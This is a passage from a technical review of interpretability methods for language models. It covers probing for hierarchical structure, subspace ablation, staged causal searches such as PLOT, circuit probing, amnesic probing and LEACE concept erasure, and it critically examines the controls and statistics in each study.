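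The same confound could explain part of the transfer result. Dawes and colleagues applied the probes to trees with three or four levels below the root, some of them with nodes missing. The distance probe's correlation remained high, while the depth probe's fell to between 0.2 and 0.3. In a larger tree, distance still matches position on a shortest path, but depth doesn't. Dawes and colleagues suggest instead that distance depends only on the relations between nodes, whereas depth requires a stable reference to the root. The distance probe was also more accurate when the model had solved the problem correctly. The researchers treat this as a hint that the model uses the structure, but the confound could also produce this result, because wrong answers can break the match between distance and position.

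The researchers fitted the probes to five separate parts of the training data and found similar subspaces each time. Some similarity is expected by chance if the fits use the same 10 components, because two random five-dimensional subspaces of a 10-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of 0.5 between them.

### Removing the probe's subspace

Dawes and colleagues then had the largest reasoning model answer again, using only problems it had originally solved. At every token, they removed six dimensions from the model's state at layer 31, five identified by the distance probe and one by the depth probe.

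They compared the result with the effect of removing:

- six random dimensions
- the first six principal components of the activations over the whole chain of thought
- the first six principal components of the activations for node labels
- the entire state at that layer

Removing the probe's subspace lowered accuracy about as much as removing the first six components from the chain of thought. Removing the first six components for node labels lowered it slightly more. Removing the entire state reduced accuracy to zero.

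These results show that solving the problems depends on something in the probe's subspace, but they don't show that it depends on the tree structure in particular. Principal components capture whatever varies most, without any reference to trees, yet removing them did at least as much damage. The comparison with the node-label components is also imperfect, because the probe's six dimensions lie within the first 10 components and so must share at least two dimensions with the first six.

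Random dimensions are a weak control for the opposite reason. In a space of thousands of dimensions, six random ones usually contain very little of the state, whereas the probe was restricted to the 10 components with the most variance. Six random dimensions within those 10 components would be a closer comparison.

When the researchers kept 50 components instead of 10, the probes' predictions correlated much better with the true structure, but removing the probes' subspace changed the model's output much less. They conclude that the additional directions matter less to the model's behaviour. As with the least-squares directions that Emneby and colleagues tested, the small effect is unsurprising if activations vary little along the added directions.

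Dawes and colleagues chose 10 components partly because the ablation had a larger effect with that number. They describe the resulting subspace as one interpretable part of the representation, not all of the hierarchical information. The choice also confines the probe to high-variance directions, which helps explain why the probe and the principal components had similar effects.

### Hierarchy in mathematical reasoning

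The researchers repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, with 400 chains of thought from each of the two 14B models. These texts contain no explicit tree, so the researchers used another language model to label which earlier steps each step depended on. A step can depend on several others, so the dependencies form a more general graph than a tree. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens in each step.

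The signals were weaker than on the tree task. The best distance probes had correlations of 0.29 in the reasoning model and 0.26 in the chat model, and the best depth probes had correlations of 0.49 and 0.52.

The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on problems it had originally solved.

| Directions removed | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.75 | 6.23 |
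| Depth direction | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance subspace | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Both | 4.40 | 39.02 |

Removing the distance subspace made the reasoning model lose about 20 answers out of 364, while removing random directions made it lose about 10. Chance could plausibly produce this gap. Removing both the distance subspace and the depth direction did less damage than removing the distance subspace alone, which also suggests that differences of a few answers mean little here.

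The chat model's result is much clearer, with about 103 of 305 answers lost, against 19. But the chat model was also more sensitive to the removal of random directions. Dawes and colleagues suggest that its computation is more fragile and more concentrated in a few directions, and they don't conclude that it represents hierarchy more strongly.

The last dataset was HiBench, a benchmark of hierarchical reasoning problems. The researchers studied two kinds of question about trees, one about leaves and the other about common ancestors. The reasoning model's depth probe reached a correlation of 0.91 on these questions, but its distance probe reached only 0.37. The model answered almost none of the leaf questions correctly, so only the 82 common-ancestor questions give a usable ablation result. It answered 33 of those correctly before the ablation.

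| Directions removed | Still correct, out of 33 | Newly correct, out of 49 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe subspace | 17 | 16 | 33 |
| Random directions | 24 | 11 | 35 |

Removing the probe's subspace turned 16 correct answers into wrong ones and 16 wrong answers into correct ones, so accuracy didn't change. The subspace affects which questions the model answers correctly, but it doesn't seem necessary for reaching the same accuracy.

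This result also bears on the tree task and GSM8K experiments, where Dawes and colleagues measured accuracy after ablation only on problems the model had originally solved. Any changed answer could therefore only lower the score, and the reported losses leave out any answers that became correct. The comparison with random directions removes part of this bias, but not all of it, if ablating the probe's subspace simply disturbs the model more than ablating random directions does.

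### Nested categories in the output vocabulary

A hierarchy can also consist of categories within categories, as when animals include mammals and birds. According to *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026), Park and colleagues (2025) found that hierarchical concepts occupy approximately orthogonal subspaces in a language model's unembedding. The unembedding is the part of the model that turns its final state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. It contains one vector per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the state.

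Perpendicular directions suit nested categories because the subcategory can change while the parent category stays fixed. Suppose the vector for "animal" is (1, 0, 0), for "mammal" (1, 1, 0) and for "bird" (1, 0, 1). The first coordinate marks something as an animal, and the other two distinguish kinds of animal. Moving from "mammal" to "bird" adds (0, −1, 1), which leaves the first coordinate unchanged. As in the Pythagorean embedding, each link has its own axis.

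The two features of the toy network aren't nested in this way. Changing u from −1 to +1 adds (1, 0) to the state whether c is +1 or −1, so both classes have the same subdivision. In a nested hierarchy, each class has its own subdivision. For instance, the difference between mammals and birds applies to animals but not to plants.

Orthogonality alone is weak evidence for a hierarchy. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016, so vectors for unrelated concepts can also be nearly perpendicular. The stronger evidence in the small example is that "mammal" and "bird" share a component with "animal" and that the remaining differences are perpendicular to it.

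Park and colleagues' method also applies only to concepts expressed as single tokens, which excludes most names of people and many names of places. It examines the fixed vectors at the model's output, so it doesn't show how the model determines that a particular thing belongs to a category.

### One linear map for each level

Sakata and colleagues studied intermediate layers instead, using a method they call Linear Hierarchical Encoding. They used hierarchies in five domains: locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. One chain runs from Japan to Eastern Asia to Asia. They kept only relations that the model could identify in a multiple-choice test, to avoid looking for knowledge it lacked.

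The method fits a separate map for each domain and each step between levels. Take the step from city to country, with Osaka as the child and Japan as the parent. The state at the last token of "Osaka" at an earlier layer is s, and the average state over the tokens of "Japan" at a later layer is o. The map approximates the model's computation between them as

o ≈ Ws + b.

Sakata and colleagues estimated W by averaging the model's derivatives over eight examples. These derivatives give the change in the later state for a small change in the earlier one. To run the map backwards, they applied an approximate inverse of W to o − b. They averaged the results over examples and scaled the average to length one, which gave a direction for "part of Japan" at the earlier layer.

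The map can produce directions for parents that weren't in the fitting data because it isn't tied to particular parents. The researchers fitted the location maps to places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

They used two scores. Accuracy is the share of children whose state has a larger product with the correct parent's direction than with any other parent's. The second score, which they call causality, comes from an intervention. To move Paris from France to Germany, they subtracted the direction for "part of France" from the state for "Paris" and added the direction for "part of Germany". The intervention succeeded if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

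They compared their method with a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that separates classes by a wide gap, and with the average state of each parent's children. The table gives accuracy first and causality second for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Domain | Linear Hierarchical Encoding | SVM | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68, 0.67 | 0.55, 0.58 | 0.41, 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.36, 0.20 | 0.29, 0.05 |
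| People | 0.89, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.32 | 0.47, 0.10 |
| Organisations | 0.93, 0.57 | 0.72, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72, 0.57 | 0.55, 0.28 | 0.44, 0.18 |

The new method scored highest throughout, even though the SVM had the advantage of training on some of the test data. The researchers included that data because an SVM can't predict a class it has never seen.

The ranking is less consistent in other models. In Qwen3-14B, averaging had a slightly higher causality score for locations (0.55 against 0.53) and organisms (0.15 against 0.12). Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may not linearly represent the information behind its predictions. The scores also depend on the prompt. When the researchers replaced the multiple-choice prompt with simple sentences, Qwen3-14B's causality score for people rose from 0.28 to 0.78. In Llama-3.1-8B, averaging's score for people rose from 0.10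 to 0.70, much closer to the new method's 0.92. Some of averaging's poor performance in the table therefore comes from the prompt.

To estimate how many dimensions the hierarchy occupies, the researchers varied the rank of the inverse map, which limits how many directions it can use. The scores peaked at about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose states have between 3,072 and 5,120 dimensions. This is far more than the six dimensions in the H-probes experiment, but a distance probe only has to capture how far apart a few nodes are, while these maps have to distinguish many parents.

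### Transfer between domains

Sakata and colleagues also fitted maps in one domain and tested them in another. Accuracy stayed relatively high for many pairs of domains, but causality fell sharply, and for some pairs the interventions almost never worked. A map fitted to people can therefore help identify a city's country without giving a direction that changes the model's answer. The directions the maps read from the state also overlapped less between domains than within them.

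The researchers nevertheless found that hierarchies in different domains have similar shapes. They treated the directions in each domain as a cloud of points and used a method from topology that records how clusters and loops form as the points are joined over increasing distances. The average difference between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text. However, the hierarchical clouds were made of directions produced by the fitted maps, while the noun clouds were made of the model's own activations, so the maps may account for some of the difference.

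The interventions test whether a direction can change a child's parent, but not whether the model uses the hierarchy as a whole. If an intervention moves Paris from France to Japan, a model that relies on nested categories should also place it in Asia. Sakata and colleagues measured only the probabilities of the old and new parents at the level they edited.

Their interventions also don't show where the model uses the feature. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers computed the directions from child states at layer 12 but added them at all 32 layers, scaled to the length of the state at each layer. A successful edit shows that the directions can change the answer somewhere in the network, but not that the model reads the parent category from them at layer 12.

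## Narrowing the search from layers to heads, neurons and subspaces

To find out where a network uses a feature, researchers can first test large parts of the network, such as whole layers. They then divide the parts that affect the output into token positions, attention heads, neurons or subspaces, and test those.

Narrowing the search in stages can save a lot of work. Suppose a model has 32 layers, each with 32 heads, and each head outputs 128 numbers. Testing every number separately takes 131,072 interventions. If one layer and then one head stand out, testing the 32 layers, the 32 heads in that layer and the 128 numbers in that head takes only 192. This approach assumes that if a small part matters, the larger part containing it does too.

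### What an effect means at each level

A six-layer network whose state has two coordinates, m and y, illustrates what each kind of test can show. Both coordinates start at zero. Layer 1 adds the input's value of c to m, layer 4 adds m to y, and the other layers add nothing. The answer is the sign of y after layer 6. The table shows the results of probing for c after each layer, swapping in values from an input with the opposite c, and removing a layer's update.

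| Layer | Probe accuracy | Swap whole state | Swap m | Swap y | Remove update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Flips answer | Flips answer | No effect | No answer |
| 2 and 3 | 100% | Flips answer | Flips answer | No effect | No effect |
| 4 | 100% | Flips answer | No effect | Flips answer | No answer |
| 5 and 6 | 100% | Flips answer | No effect | Flips answer | No effect |

The network computes c at layer 1 and reads it at layer 4, but the probe's accuracy is the same after every layer because the residual stream carries information forward until a later layer overwrites it. A rise in the probe's accuracy partway through a real network is also hard to interpret, since the property may have been there earlier in a form the probe couldn't read.

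As in the two-number network, swapping the whole state doesn't show where the feature is. Removing a layer's or head's update shows whether the output depends on that update. Swapping m alone works only up to layer 3, which shows where the network reads m.

If changing a single neuron has an effect, then one coordinate of a component's output matters. A subspace can combine the coordinates of several neurons. For example, if a network used the sum of two coordinates, changing either neuron would have an effect, but the feature would occupy a single direction.

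### Matching interventions with optimal transport

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) automates the search when researchers can describe the task with a causal model, a set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. In one task, the prompt states that a banana is yellow, asks for its colour and offers four colours, each labelled with a letter. The causal model's two variables are the position of the right colour in the list and the letter at that position.

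Suppose the base prompt lists A red, B blue, C yellow and D green, and the source prompt lists H green, T yellow, P red and X blue. If we replace the base prompt's position with the source's, the answer should change from C to B, the second letter in the base prompt. If we replace the letter, the answer should be T.

PLOT takes the causal model, the network, a list of candidate sites and three sets of base and source pairs, for fitting, calibration and testing. It then works as follows:

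1. For each variable, swap in the source's value in the causal model and record how the output changes over the fitting pairs. This record is the variable's effect signature.
2. Do the same for each candidate site in the network.
3. Match variables to sites by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move weight from one set of points to another. The cost of matching a variable to a site is the squared distance between their signatures.
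4. For each variable, test the sites with the most weight on the calibration pairs and keep the best one.
5. Divide that site into blocks of coordinates or groups of principal components, and match again.
6. Combine the best pieces into one intervention, tune it on the calibration pairs and score it on the test pairs.

The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts.

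We can do the matching by hand in the original two-number network. The causal model's answer is c, and the candidate sites are the two coordinates. The base state is (1.5, 2). One source flips c, and the other flips only u.

| Swap | Change in answer when the source flips c | Change when the source flips u |
|---|---|---|
| c in the causal model | −2 | 0 |
| First coordinate | −2 | 0 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | 0 |

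The first coordinate's signature is at distance zero from c's signature, and the second's is at squared distance 4. But ordinary optimal transport gives every site an equal share of the weight, so c would have to send half of its weight to the unused coordinate. Chang and colleagues therefore use a version that relaxes this rule when many sites may be irrelevant.

That change mattered on Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model, where the coarse stage tested the state at the last token. For the position variable, ordinary transport selected layer 6 in all five runs, and swaps there scored zero. The relaxed version selected layer 17 or 19, with scores between 0.685 and 0.775. The fine stage searches only within the selected layer, so it can't correct a bad selection.

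For the letter variable, both versions chose layer 24, with scores of at least 0.965. This is weaker evidence about location, because copying the whole state so close to the output transfers the source's answer anyway, and the causal model predicts that same answer. The position variable is a better test when the two prompts use different letters, since copying the answer T would not produce B.

The next table gives test accuracy on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over five runs. The one-stage searches matched small pieces from all layers at once.

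| Method | Position | Letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, coordinates | 0.429 | 0.762 | 0.596 | 113 |
| Two stages, coordinates | 0.763 | 0.903 | 0.833 | 49 |
| One stage, principal components | 0.764 | 0.912 | 0.838 | 125 |
| Two stages, principal components | 0.764 | 0.958 | 0.861 | 68 |
| Learned mask over principal components | 0.770 | 0.944 | 0.857 | 15 |
| PLOT's layers, then distributed alignment search | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 25 |
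| Distributed alignment search in every layer | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.896 | 510 |

PLOT is most clearly useful for choosing layers for distributed alignment search. The full search trained 520 subspaces (2 variables × 26 layers × 10 sizes). With one layer chosen per variable, it trained only 20 and lost about two percentage points of accuracy. PLOT is less impressive as a complete method, because the learned mask was about as accurate and took less than a quarter of the time.

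Optimal transport may not be essential. Chang and colleagues also ran the two-stage search on coordinates with a simpler rule that ranks sites by their interchange intervention accuracy on the fitting pairs. The simpler rule scored 0.853 in 24 minutes, compared with 0.833 or 0.862 for optimal transport, depending on the method for computing the signatures. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, so the results support searching in stages more than matching by optimal transport.

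Chang and colleagues also studied a small recurrent network that adds two four-bit numbers, reading one bit of each at a time. They looked for the three internal carries and gave equal weight to test pairs that change a carry and pairs that don't. The two-stage search scored 0.792 with blocks of neurons and 0.936 with principal components. Distributed alignment search scored 0.991 whether or not PLOT had chosen the time steps, but it took 15 seconds with PLOT's choice and 55 seconds without it.

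In one run, PLOT assigned the three carries to the expected time steps, using 1, 2 and 1 principal components. Distributed alignment search used 2, 8 and 4 dimensions at the same steps. Subspace size depends partly on the method, so it doesn't directly measure how many dimensions the network uses.

### Selecting neurons by how their output clusters

*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) introduced circuit probing, which needs only labels for one variable. It can therefore be used for tasks such as predicting the next word, where nobody can write a causal model that covers every influence on the output. Circuit probing combines a contrastive objective with a search for neurons inside one block of a layer, either an attention block or an MLP block (which processes each token position separately).

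Training leaves the model's weights fixed and learns a mask that switches neurons on or off. The loss is low when the block's updates point in similar directions for inputs with the same value of the variable, and in different directions for inputs with different values. A penalty on the number of neurons favours small sets.

For example, suppose one neuron writes (c, 0) and another writes (0, 3u), where c and u are each 1 or −1. Their combined updates are (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Updates that share only c have a cosine similarity of −0.8, while those that share only u have a similarity of 0.8, so the updates cluster by u. Switching off the second neuron leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which cluster by c.

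Lepori and colleagues test the selected neurons in two ways. First, they store one update for each value of the variable and give each new update the label of the closest stored one. Then they switch off the selected neurons in the original model and measure how its behaviour changes.

The main comparison between circuit probing and ordinary probes used a one-layer transformer trained to compute (a² + b) mod 113, which requires a² but not b². At the end of training, linear and nonlinear probes both predicted b² with 100 percent accuracy, while circuit probing scored 54.9 percent. The ordinary probes could succeed because the network has to represent b, and a probe can learn to map each value of b to its square.

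Chance accuracy for circuit probing is 50 percent here. Different values of b can have squares that leave the same remainder. The squares of 2 and 111, for instance, both leave a remainder of 4. The classifier stores only one example for each remainder, so an update that identifies b but not its square gives the right label about half the time.

Circuit probing also tracked how the network learned a². Its accuracy passed 90 percent before epoch 10,000, well before the network generalised to new inputs at around epoch 17,500. Ordinary probes could read a² almost from the start. Like circuit probing, a version of distributed alignment search indicated that the network gradually came to use a² and never used b².

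The ablation test was less selective, because switching off the neurons chosen for b² also destroyed the network's performance. Ablation is therefore informative about a variable only if the selected neurons first pass the clustering test. Even then, the damage may not be specific to that variable. In a similar network trained to compute a² − b², the mask for a² kept about 53 percent of the parameters, and removing half of a block would probably hurt any task.

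Lepori and colleagues used a better control when they searched GPT2-Small for the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. After "the farmers that the taxi driver admires", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Switching off the neurons selected in layer 6's attention block reduced subject-verb agreement more than switching off those selected in any other block. Switching off random sets of the same size from the remaining neurons did not reduce it.

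Linear probes decoded the subject's number from early layers onwards, and their accuracy stayed at its maximum through the rest of the network, so the accuracy curve didn't distinguish layer 6 from the layers around it. The curve also suggests that the number is available before layer 6. The ablation identifies a block that the model depends on, which may come later than the first block to compute the property.

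### From heads to single neurons

A search can also use important heads to choose neurons in other parts of the network. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) do this in two models that process images and text. They first replace each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and select the heads whose replacement lowers performance on a task most. They then calculate how much each MLP neuron adds directly to the score of the right answer, and rank the neurons by how much disrupting the selected heads reduces this contribution.

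Wang and colleagues tested this ranking on four tasks by masking neurons and measuring how much performance fell. By this measure, it identified important neurons better than earlier methods. It doesn't require a separate intervention for every neuron, but it may miss neurons that affect the answer through later layers.

In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a search can narrow in five models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Their prompts contained a record with a website's domain name and IP address, and the model had to copy one of them.

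The researchers removed attention heads one at a time and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer. They further tested the 50 heads whose removal caused the largest falls by swapping their outputs between the retrieval question and a question about the website's category. They then discarded heads that also mattered for unrelated questions or responded to network vocabulary alone. Between one and nine heads remained in each model. Detectors trained on these heads' outputs recognised retrieval prompts with 99.5 to 100 percent accuracy.

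The researchers then looked for single neurons within these heads, where a neuron is one number in a head's output. They ranked the neurons twice, by how much damage removing each one caused and by how well its activation predicted the type of prompt. The table compares detectors that used the top neuron from the removal ranking with detectors that used all the selected heads.

| Model | Heads selected | Neuron AUROC, original data | Same neuron in both rankings? | Heads AUROC, new data | Neuron AUROC, new data |
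|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 of 128 | 1.000 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 1,152 | 0.665 | No | 1.000 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 of 128 | 1.000 | No | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 of 280 | 1.000 | No | 0.995 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 of 224 | 0.969 | No | 0.971 | 0.463 |

Kadir and colleagues conclude that responsibility is concentrated in a single neuron only in Qwen3.5-4B, where one neuron did as well as all nine heads and both rankings chose it. However, a detector's score measures only decodability. A more direct test of responsibility would compare the damage from removing the neuron with that from removing its whole head.

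The new data contained 500 internet records from another source and 500 trivia questions. The head detectors transferred well, but most of the neuron detectors did only slightly better than guessing, or did worse. Even the head detectors may partly be responding to the question. In a separate control, both Gemma detectors flagged every retrieval question even when the prompt contained no record. The trivia questions don't fully test for this because they contain neither a record nor a request for an address.

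### When two parts carry the same signal

All the searches that begin by removing one part at a time can miss redundant copies. Suppose two heads output identical signals, a and b, and a third outputs d. The network's output is the larger of a and b, plus 0.2d. On an input where all three signals are 1, removals have these effects:

| Removed | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 0 |
| a | 1.2 | 0 |
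| b | 1.2 | 0 |
| d | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| a and b | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A search that removes heads one at a time keeps d and discards a and b, although a and b account for most of the output. Searching from coarse to fine helps if a and b are in the same layer, because removing that layer has a large effect. If removing any single head in the layer then has little effect, this suggests redundancy. If a and b are in different layers, the coarse stage misses them too.

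Adding a signal can reveal an effect that is not visible when the signal is removed. On an input where a and b are both zero, setting either to 1 raises the output by 1. Kadir and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they tested each model's selected heads together. Replacing these heads' outputs at the last token with those from the category question lowered the right answer's log-probability by 0.103 nats in Qwen3.5-4B, by 0.020 in Qwen3.5-9B and by almost nothing in the other three models. Making the replacement in the other direction raised it by 0.18 to 9.35 nats, and in every model the increase was larger than with random heads.

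Kadir and colleagues attribute the small drops to the models' near-certainty about the answer. Near-certainty could make a modest loss of confidence hard to detect, although a log-probability near zero can still fall a long way. The drops may also be small because other heads carry the same information. Under either explanation, the evidence that the selected heads matter comes mainly from adding their signal.

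The remedy is to test parts jointly. Testing all pairs would find a and b, but a model with 1,152 heads has 662,976 pairs, and testing pairs would still miss a signal with three copies. Removing a large group and restoring its members one at a time takes less compute. In the example, removing all three heads reduces the output to zero, and restoring either a or b brings it back to 1. Each joint removal also needs to be compared with removing random groups of the same size.

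Greedy searches, which add one part at a time to the group they remove, don't fully solve the problem. In the example, such a search would remove d first. Removing a or b alone next would have no effect, so the search may stop before it has removed both. Kadir and colleagues ran a greedy search as a check on their first method, but they considered only the 30 heads whose individual removal did the most damage, which could easily have excluded a redundant head.

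Redundancy may also explain why Lepori and colleagues found no single block in GPT2-Medium where switching off the selected neurons substantially reduced subject–verb agreement. They saw only small drops, for the attention blocks in layers 7 and 18, and suggest that several blocks compute the subject's number redundantly. Switching off the selected neurons in both attention blocks together would test this. If the two blocks hold copies, the combined drop should be much larger than the sum of the separate drops.

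## Testing use by removing information

Switching off a head or neuron removes everything it carries. To test a single property, researchers remove only the directions that carry it:

1. Fit one or more directions for the property at a site, for example with a probe.
2. Project them out of the state. For one direction with unit vector v, the new state is h′ = h − (v·h)v, which has no component along v.
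3. Run the remaining layers on h′ and measure how the output changes.
4. Repeat with a random subspace that has the same number of dimensions.

If removing the fitted subspace changes the output more than removing random ones, the output depended on something in that subspace.

In the toy network, the result depends heavily on which direction we remove.

| Direction removed | New state | Output | Correct answers | Can a new probe read c? |
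|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (c + 0.5u, 0) | c + 0.5u | 100% | Yes |
| (1, 0) | (0, 2c) | 0 | No answer | Yes |
| (1, 2), the difference in means | (0.4u, −0.2u) | 0.4u | 50% | No |

Removing the second coordinate changes no answers, but only because the network still reads c from the first. Researchers therefore need to fit a new probe to the edited states before interpreting a null result. If the new probe can still read the property, the removal was incomplete. The same problem arises when a search switches off only one of two redundant heads.

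Removing the difference in means deletes c completely. The outputs become +0.4 or −0.4 depending only on u, so accuracy falls to 50 percent. The drop shows that the output depended on something along (1, 2), although the network reads only (1, 0).

As in the tree-probe experiments, the random control is easy to beat in a large network. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures, on average, k/d of the total variance or squared gradient. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space therefore holds about 0.02 percent of the variance on average, while a fitted direction may hold far more. A stricter control removes as much variance as the fitted subspace holds.

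### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to BERT's word predictions by removing six properties, including a word's part of speech, its grammatical relation to the word it depends on, and whether it starts or ends a phrase.

They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a linear classifier, projects out its directions, fits another classifier to what remains, and repeats. They stopped when a new classifier scored within one point of always guessing the most common label.

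Repeated removal can erase more than necessary. On the toy states, a support vector machine, the classifier they used, first finds the direction (1, 4). Removing it leaves (0.94, −0.24) when c and u are both +1, (−0.94, 0.24) when both are −1, and (0, 0) when they differ. A new classifier still gets three of the four states right, so a second round removes the only remaining direction, which erases u along with c.

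The next table gives the results at BERT's final layer, where the state has 768 dimensions. BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly before any removal. The last two columns give its accuracy, in percent, first after removing the property and then after removing the same number of random directions instead.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Property removed | Random removed |
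|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The clearest positive result is for coarse part of speech, where removal lowered accuracy by 32 points and the random control lowered it by about 4. The 87-point drop for grammatical relations is mostly uninformative because removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with each word hidden, so that BERT had to predict it from context. Accuracy then fell to 4.7 percent whether they removed grammatical relations or random directions, so this test gives no evidence that BERT uses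 grammatical relations.

A probe decoded phrase boundaries with accuracy about 25 points above the baseline, yet removing them didn't reduce BERT's accuracy. This is good evidence that probe accuracy doesn't imply use at that layer. It doesn't show that BERT never uses phrase boundaries, because removing them from the middle layers did reduce accuracy when the words were hidden, most clearly at layer 6 for phrase ends.

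Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance across the six properties (p = 0.871). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only six points, a rank correlation must be about 0.89 or more to reach the usual level of significance. Raw accuracy also overstates how well the named-entity probe does, since it is only 7 points above guessing. If we instead rank the probes by how far they exceed the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, the correlation with the drop in word accuracy is 0.77. But the drops partly reflect how many directions were available to remove, so this correlation isn't strong evidence either. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that properties that were easier to extract did tend to guide a model's predictions.

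BERT's errors are more informative than the correlation. After part-of-speech information was removed, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" in some sentences with "rotate", "say" and "final". It predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the removal. When the words were hidden, accuracy on determiners fell from 82 to 17 percent, while removing random directions left it at 84 percent. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 percent. A model that uses part of speech to choose between function words and content words should fail in this way, and general damage wouldn't obviously produce the same pattern.

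Elazar and colleagues also tested whether removing a property destroyed other information. They gave BERT the correct label for the removed property and retrained the final prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse part of speech but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too. Full recovery is less conclusive, because BERT may use the label to make up for other lost information.

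When the words were visible and the researchers removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. Linear removal leaves nonlinear traces, and later layers can apparently use these to make the property linearly readable again. A small effect from an early removal may therefore mean that the network recovered the information. The largest effect was a 41-point drop after removal at layer 11, although probes could read part of speech with over 80 percent accuracy at every layer.

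### Erasing a property in one step

Closed-form linear erasure calculates what to remove directly from the means and covariances of the data. It works because no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if every class has the same mean state.

To see why, take a probe with a convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy. Replacing every state in a class with the class mean can't raise the average loss. If the class means are equal, the probe then receives the same input every time, so its output is constant. The original loss is therefore at least as high as the loss of that constant output.

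For a property with two values, projecting out the difference in means is enough to make the class means equal. LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, instead finds the linear map that makes them equal while moving the states as little as possible, as measured by average squared distance. If δ is the difference in means, Σ the covariance matrix and μ the overall mean, the map for two classes is

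h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

This combines the filter and pattern from neuroimaging. The fraction uses the least-squares filter to read the property, and the subtraction moves the state along the pattern. In the toy network, μ is (0, 0), δ is (2, 4) and the fraction equals c/2. The formula therefore subtracts c(1, 2), leaving (0.5u, 0), the part of the state that came from u. The average squared change is 5, compared with 5.05 for projecting out the difference in means.

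The guarantee covers only linear probes. Both classes of the property c × u already have the mean (0, 0), so linear erasure would change nothing, even though a lookup table can read c × u from the state. The later layers of a real network are nonlinear and might be able to read it too.

### Completeness, selectivity and validation probes

A removal should delete all of the target property and nothing else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) turn these two requirements into scores. They use validation probes, which they fit on separate data from the probes that guide the intervention. A validation probe takes a state and returns a probability for each value of a property.

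The scores compare two sets of probabilities by their total variation distance δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. (This δ is a number, unlike the vector in the LEACE formula.) Let P be the validation probe's probabilities for the target property after the intervention. If the property has k values and U gives each of them probability 1/k, then

completeness of a removal = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] × δ(P, U).

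For an intervention that sets the property to a new value, completeness is 1 − δ(P, P*), where P* assigns probability 1 to the new value.

Selectivity concerns a property that the intervention should leave alone. Let Q be its probabilities before the intervention and Q′ its probabilities afterwards:

selectivity = 1 − δ(Q′, Q)/m,

where m is the largest distance possible from Q. Canby and colleagues average this over the other properties if there are several. They define reliability as the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 2CS/(C + S), so an intervention that does nothing can't score well by being perfectly selective.

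Suppose we remove a two-valued property and the validation probe still gives one value a probability of 0.8. The distance from an even split is 0.3, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. If the probabilities for another property move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2 and m is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78. Reliability is then about 0.53.

These scores depend on which parts of the state the validation probe reads. Suppose we zero the second coordinate in the toy example. A validation probe that reads this coordinate now gives each value of c a probability of 0.5, so completeness is 1. But a confident probe that reads the first coordinate still predicts c correctly, so completeness is close to 0. A probe fitted to the edited states would show whether c can still be predicted from them, but Canby and colleagues fitted their probes only to unedited states.

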